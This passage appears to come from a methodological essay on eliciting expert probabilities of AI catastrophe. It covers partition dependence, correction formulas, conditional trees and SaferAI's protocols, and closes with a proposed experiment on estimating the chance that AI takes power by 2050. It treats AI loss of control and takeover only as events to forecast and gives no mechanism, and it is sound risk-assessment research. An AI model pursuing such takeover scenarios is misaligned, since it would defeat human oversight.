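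A one-off catastrophe probably meets only one of MacGregor and Armstrong's two conditions. Its probability may be extremely small, and people whose median answer moved from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the form changed clearly have little feel for such numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong mention tiny probabilities as another kind of extreme value but did not test them. The other condition is that the parts be easier to judge than the whole. When superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's model, their answers for the trillion-dollar failure alone ranged from 0.001% to 100%, so at least that stage does not seem easier to judge. Few studies have compared multiplied chains of yes-or-no probabilities with direct forecasts of the same events, so the accuracy of such chains is largely unknown.

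### Subtracting the equal share

If people's answers mix their beliefs with equal shares, an analyst can try to take the equal shares out again. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu base a correction on this idea. In a yes-or-no question the equal share is always one half, so every answer contains the same unwanted amount, and it disappears when the analyst subtracts one answer from another. For two events A and B that cannot both happen, their weighted-average model implies:

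corrected P(A) = (judged P(A or B) − judged P(B)) / (1 − w)

As before, w is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. Suppose w is 0.25 and a forecaster answers three separate questions about AI catastrophe, with each catastrophe assigned to a single cause.

| Yes-or-no question | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe through misuse | 4% | 15.5% |
| A catastrophe through loss of control | 6% | 17% |
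| A catastrophe through either | 10% | 20% |

The analyst sees only the last column. The answers for misuse and loss of control each include the unwanted amount, and the answer for "either" includes it once, so adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves that amount: 15.5% + 17% − 20% = 12.5%. The pull, w, is twice this, or 25%. Subtracting 12.5 percentage points from each answer gives 3% for misuse and 4.5% for loss of control, and dividing these by 1 − w = 0.75 recovers the beliefs of 4% and 6%.

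The method is sensitive to small changes in the answers because it relies on small differences between much larger numbers. If the forecaster had said 18% instead of 17% for loss of control, the corrected figure for misuse would fall from 4% to 2.7%. The correction also assumes that the pull follows a weighted average, which is doubtful for rare events. If the answers follow Suleymanov's formula instead (with λ at 0.7), the corrected total is 14.3%. That is closer to the forecaster's 10% belief than the 17.7% they would give directly, but still well above it. Clemen and Ulu describe their evidence for the method as preliminary.

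### When people remember their earlier answers

A forecaster who has just answered 15.5% and 17% may add them and give 32.5% for "either". The formula would then estimate the pull as zero and leave both inflated answers unchanged, so consistency between answers can hide the bias.

Prava and colleagues built a model to deal with this. It distinguishes two ways in which earlier answers carry over into later ones. People may repeat something close to their last answer, or they may calculate a new answer from several old ones. In simplified form, the model is:

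answer = w₁ × belief + w₂ × equal share + w₃ × last answer + w₄ × calculated answer + random error

The analyst asks overlapping questions that divide the same possibilities in different ways, then uses weighted least squares, a standard method, to find the beliefs and weights that best fit all the answers, with the weights adding up to one. According to the project's report to the US National Science Foundation, reproduced by Grantome, the researchers tried this on answers from students and a broader web survey and found both partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people. Changing the order of the questions, or whether they appeared on the same screen, affected the size of the biases but did not eliminate them.

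Correcting stated probabilities this way requires a long questionnaire. Even with only three possible outcomes, the model has two unknown beliefs and three unknown weights. One yes-or-no question about each outcome and one question about all three provide only five independent numbers, so none are left to estimate random error. Experts on AI risk may not tolerate many more questions that look like repeats. Any mistake in the assumed formula also carries over into the corrected probabilities, and nobody can check those against real catastrophes. The project report suggests comparing the stated and corrected probabilities to see whether a decision would change, a modest use that seems right for AI.

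### Several partitions and several experts

A simpler remedy is to ask about the same event using several diagrams and average the answers. MacGregor's review similarly recommends applying more than one decomposition to a problem and resolving the results into one estimate. The table shows the results for a forecaster who believes the risk is 10%, with the pull toward equal shares again set at 0.25.

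| Branches on the diagram | Equal share for catastrophe | Total for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 20% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe; no catastrophe | 75% | 26% |
| Catastrophe; three kinds of good outcome | 25% | 14% |
| Average | 50% | 20% |

The average depends less on any single diagram, but it is still twice the forecaster's belief, because all three equal shares are above 10%. Averaging removes the bias only if the errors are in opposite directions. The analyst also chooses which diagrams to include, so the range from 14% to 26% matters as much as the average.

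Asking for conditional probabilities does not avoid partition dependence. Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, found that people typically answer such questions by dividing the possibilities into cases they treat as equally likely, removing those the condition rules out, and counting the rest. Suppose a safeguard has failed and investigators have ruled out everything except a software fault and human error. Someone who counts cases will give human error 50%. If the analyst lists two kinds of software fault, the same person may give it 33%.

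*Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses another difficulty, which arises when experts draw their own diagrams. Suppose one expert divides a 10% risk into 4% for misuse and 6% for loss of control. Another divides an 8% risk into 5% for attacks on infrastructure and 3% for everything else. The analyst can average the two totals to get 9%, but cannot average the parts, because misuse and attacks on infrastructure overlap by an unknown amount. Both experts could fill in a finer diagram that, for example, separates misuse involving infrastructure from other misuse. Their answers would then be comparable, but the new branches could also influence the probabilities they give.

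### Changing what people see, and when

Some remedies are meant to prevent the distortion rather than correct it. One is to describe the catastrophe and its absence in equal detail, such as by listing four ways AI could cause a disaster and four ways people could prevent one. This should stop the estimate from rising just because the analyst wrote more about disaster. But dividing probability equally among these branches still gives the catastrophe 50%, so answers about rare events will stay too high. Someone also has to judge whether the two lists are equally convincing, and a list of far-fetched safeguards could do more harm than no list.

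Experts can also draw the model's structure themselves before they see any numbers or anyone else's diagram. They are then less likely to leave out what the analyst left out, and comparing their diagrams may reveal a route that only one of them thought of. Drawing a diagram takes far more time than filling in a form, and experts who learned about AI risk from the same few reports may still leave out the same things.

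It takes less work to hide the default values until experts have filled in an empty form. The experts then see the baseline and may revise their answers, and the analyst keeps both versions. Green and colleagues similarly advise asking people for their adjustments to a statistical forecast before showing them the forecast, and recording the reasons for any revision. But a baseline can contain real information. In SaferAI's malware pilot, experts could infer something about the attackers' capability from the 25% baseline. A form that withholds such a number should therefore include the facts behind it, such as past incidents and the company's defences.

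Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would accept the numbers he was given. They falsified both the number and the reasoning for 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. More projects should copy this check, since it takes almost no effort. But the test involved only one person, and an expert can spot bad reasoning more easily than a number that is slightly too high, so the result is weak evidence about subtler anchoring.

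Randomly assigning people to different structures measures how much the structure affects their answers, although it does not correct those answers. The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Suppose that experts' estimates typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the range among Carlsmith's reviewers. Researchers would then need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between two structures at the usual 5% significance level.

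Asking for a direct estimate before showing the components makes the effect of structure much easier to measure. Researchers can then compare the total from each person's components with that person's direct estimate, which largely cancels out disagreement between optimists and pessimists. If the ratio between the two figures typically varies only by a factor of two, about 16 people per group are enough. However, people may remember their direct estimate and adjust the components to match it, which would make the structure look less influential than it is.

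### Why the rule for combining estimates comes first

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, asked people for a direct estimate both before and after the component estimates. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain forecast three decisions, including whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. After giving a probability, participants estimated May's chance of winning such an election and how high that chance would have to be for her to call one. Then they answered the original question again.

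Participants changed their direct estimate in only about 30% of cases. In those cases, their average squared error fell by 0.05 (0 is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). This is some evidence that thinking about components helps even if the analyst never combines them, although people who choose to revise may differ from those who don't.

Gomez and colleagues also combined the components with four formulas. One assumed that the decision-maker always takes the better option. It almost always produced forecasts of 0% or 100%, which were less accurate than the direct estimates. The other three gave more moderate forecasts and were more accurate than the direct estimates. Whether the same judgments did better or worse than direct estimates therefore depended on the formula the analyst chose.

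The success of the moderate formulas does not justify using them for catastrophes. One of them can only give answers from 27% to 73%. That restriction is sensible for forecasters who know little, and around half of the scores in the experiment were worse than the score for always answering 50%. But it would be absurd for an event with a 1% chance, because the formula's answer would be at least 27%.

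An analyst with a direct estimate of 20% and a multiplied estimate of 5% faces the same kind of choice. They could use either figure, the ordinary average (12.5%) or the geometric mean (10%). Each rule can be defended. Yudkowsky's argument favours the direct estimate, while the experiments on detailed stories favour the multiplied one. An analyst who chooses after seeing the numbers can pick whichever rule supports what they already believed, perhaps without noticing. Experts asked to "reflect" until their two figures agree can do the same, because they can change any component to reach agreement.

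Fixing the rule in advance prevents this, though it does not make the rule correct. Averaging is a reasonable default. Green and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies in which combining forecasts reduced error by an average of 12% relative to the typical error of the individual forecasts. The gain would probably be smaller for a direct and a multiplied estimate from the same person, because these share many of the same mistakes, whereas the studies mostly combined ordinary forecasts made by different methods.

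### Conditional trees for AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a different kind of diagram, in which the branches are warning signs instead of causes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Participants first gave a direct estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would substantially change their estimate. When doing so, they sometimes assumed that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

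The researchers turned these ideas into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecasts a lot.

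The interviews produced better questions than those popular on forecasting websites. Of the 13 interview questions compared, 9 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only eight forecasters.

Conditional trees are much less useful for deciding how large the risk is. They rely on the same formula as dividing a question by an event B, so a coherent person's tree always gives back their direct estimate:

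| Forecaster | Chance of the warning sign | Risk if it appears | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 65% | 15% | 20% |

Both of these invented trees are consistent, and neither shows who is right. In the institute's published diagram for experts, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the risk on each branch by multiplying the experts' average estimate of 17% by the average proportional change that each warning sign would cause. The branch risks are therefore not independent evidence of the total either.

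The trees make it possible to test whether people update as they said they would. If a forecaster says that a warning sign would raise their estimate from 2% to 11%, and the sign appears by 2030, researchers can ask for the estimate again and see whether it has risen as predicted. That would provide evidence on Yudkowsky's suspicion that people learn too little from events they only imagine. The participants were either experts who were very worried about AI or superforecasters who were fairly sceptical, so a difference between the groups could reflect their views on AI as much as their forecasting skill.

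### What existing protocols prescribe

Established protocols for questioning experts deal with anchoring more thoroughly than with structure. In the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI uses, experts answer alone before a group discussion and again after it, and the analyst combines only the second set of answers. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asking for the lowest and highest plausible values alongside each best guess is meant to reduce errors in people's confidence. It may also discourage experts from settling on the first number they think of.

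Having people give their first answers privately limits the influence of colleagues. Studies of Delphi, a similar method, offer some support for this approach. Green and colleagues cite a review in which Delphi was more accurate than unstructured groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and neither clearly better nor worse in two. *Scalable Delphi* also mentions protocols that give more weight to experts who perform better. But these rules mostly govern how people answer the questions, so a panel can follow all of them while every member uses the same misleading diagram.

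SaferAI's methodology for AI risk models gives the most specific recent advice on how to structure a model. Murray and colleagues keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate it, but don't divide it if there are data on how often it succeeds overall. They leave out steps that the attack doesn't strictly need and steps that could fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers. Checking for these two kinds of step would have revealed errors in the debate over AI doom, including Adelstein's apparent double counting of reasons for hope about alignment.

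Murray and colleagues acknowledge that finer detail has drawbacks. An expert who judges a whole step can allow for routes that nobody listed, whereas a list of narrow parts will miss some. Different experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each part, so that the combined result describes no coherent scenario. Their rule of avoiding steps where different outcomes would send the attacker down different paths is more questionable. It keeps the arithmetic simple, but real attackers try something else when they fail, and a model without those second attempts could make the risk look too low.

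Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk, and note that structural choices are hard to revisit once a project has made them. Bayesian networks, which show how each event depends on others, could handle correlated stages, but an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of those causes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define that phrase. The phrase alone does not require developers to check whether another diagram would give a different answer.

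### A test for one AI model

Researchers could measure how much structure affects a particular estimate by testing two structures with about 64 participants. They might ask for the probability that AI systems permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2050. Both structures have to describe exactly that event. A few experts who don't take part in the survey should first sketch their own diagrams, without numbers, to help the researchers build the two structures.

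In the stage version, participants estimate the conditional probabilities of four stages, the last of which is the takeover itself. They also estimate the probability of a takeover that skips at least one stage, and the researchers add this to the product of the four stage estimates. In the pathway version, participants estimate the probability that a takeover begins in each of four places: inside an AI developer, at an organisation that uses the developer's systems, among freely downloadable systems, or anywhere else. The researchers assign each possible takeover to the place where it began, so they can add the four answers without double counting.

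| Group | When participants give a direct estimate | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before seeing the structure | Stages |
| 2 | Before seeing the structure | Pathways |
| 3 | After completing the structure | Stages |
| 4 | After completing the structure | Pathways |

The researchers randomly assign 16 people to each group. Everyone gets the same background facts, with equal space for reasons to expect a takeover and reasons to doubt it. The form has empty boxes, with no sliders, default values or earlier estimates. Participants don't see their total until they have finished, and the researchers keep the original answers even if someone then wants to revise them.

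Before recruiting anyone, the researchers publish their rule for calculating the main result. They will calculate each person's total, take the median for each structure in groups 1 and 2, and report the geometric mean of the two medians. Their main test of structure compares how far each person's total in those groups differs from their own direct estimate. They use groups 3 and 4 to check whether giving a direct estimate first changed people's totals, though with this many participants they could reliably detect only a difference of about fivefold or more.

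Suppose the results for groups 1 and 2 look like this:

| Median | Stages | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 9% | 9% |
| Total from the structure | 4% | 16% |

The main result is 8%, which the researchers report alongside the two diagrams' estimates of 4% and 16% and the direct estimate of 9%. The two groups began with the same median, so the fourfold gap between the diagrams is hard to attribute to one group being more pessimistic. The true risk could still lie outside the range from 4% to 16%, which covers only two diagrams. If a regulator had set a limit of 5%, readers would know that the choice of diagram alone could put the estimate above or below it.
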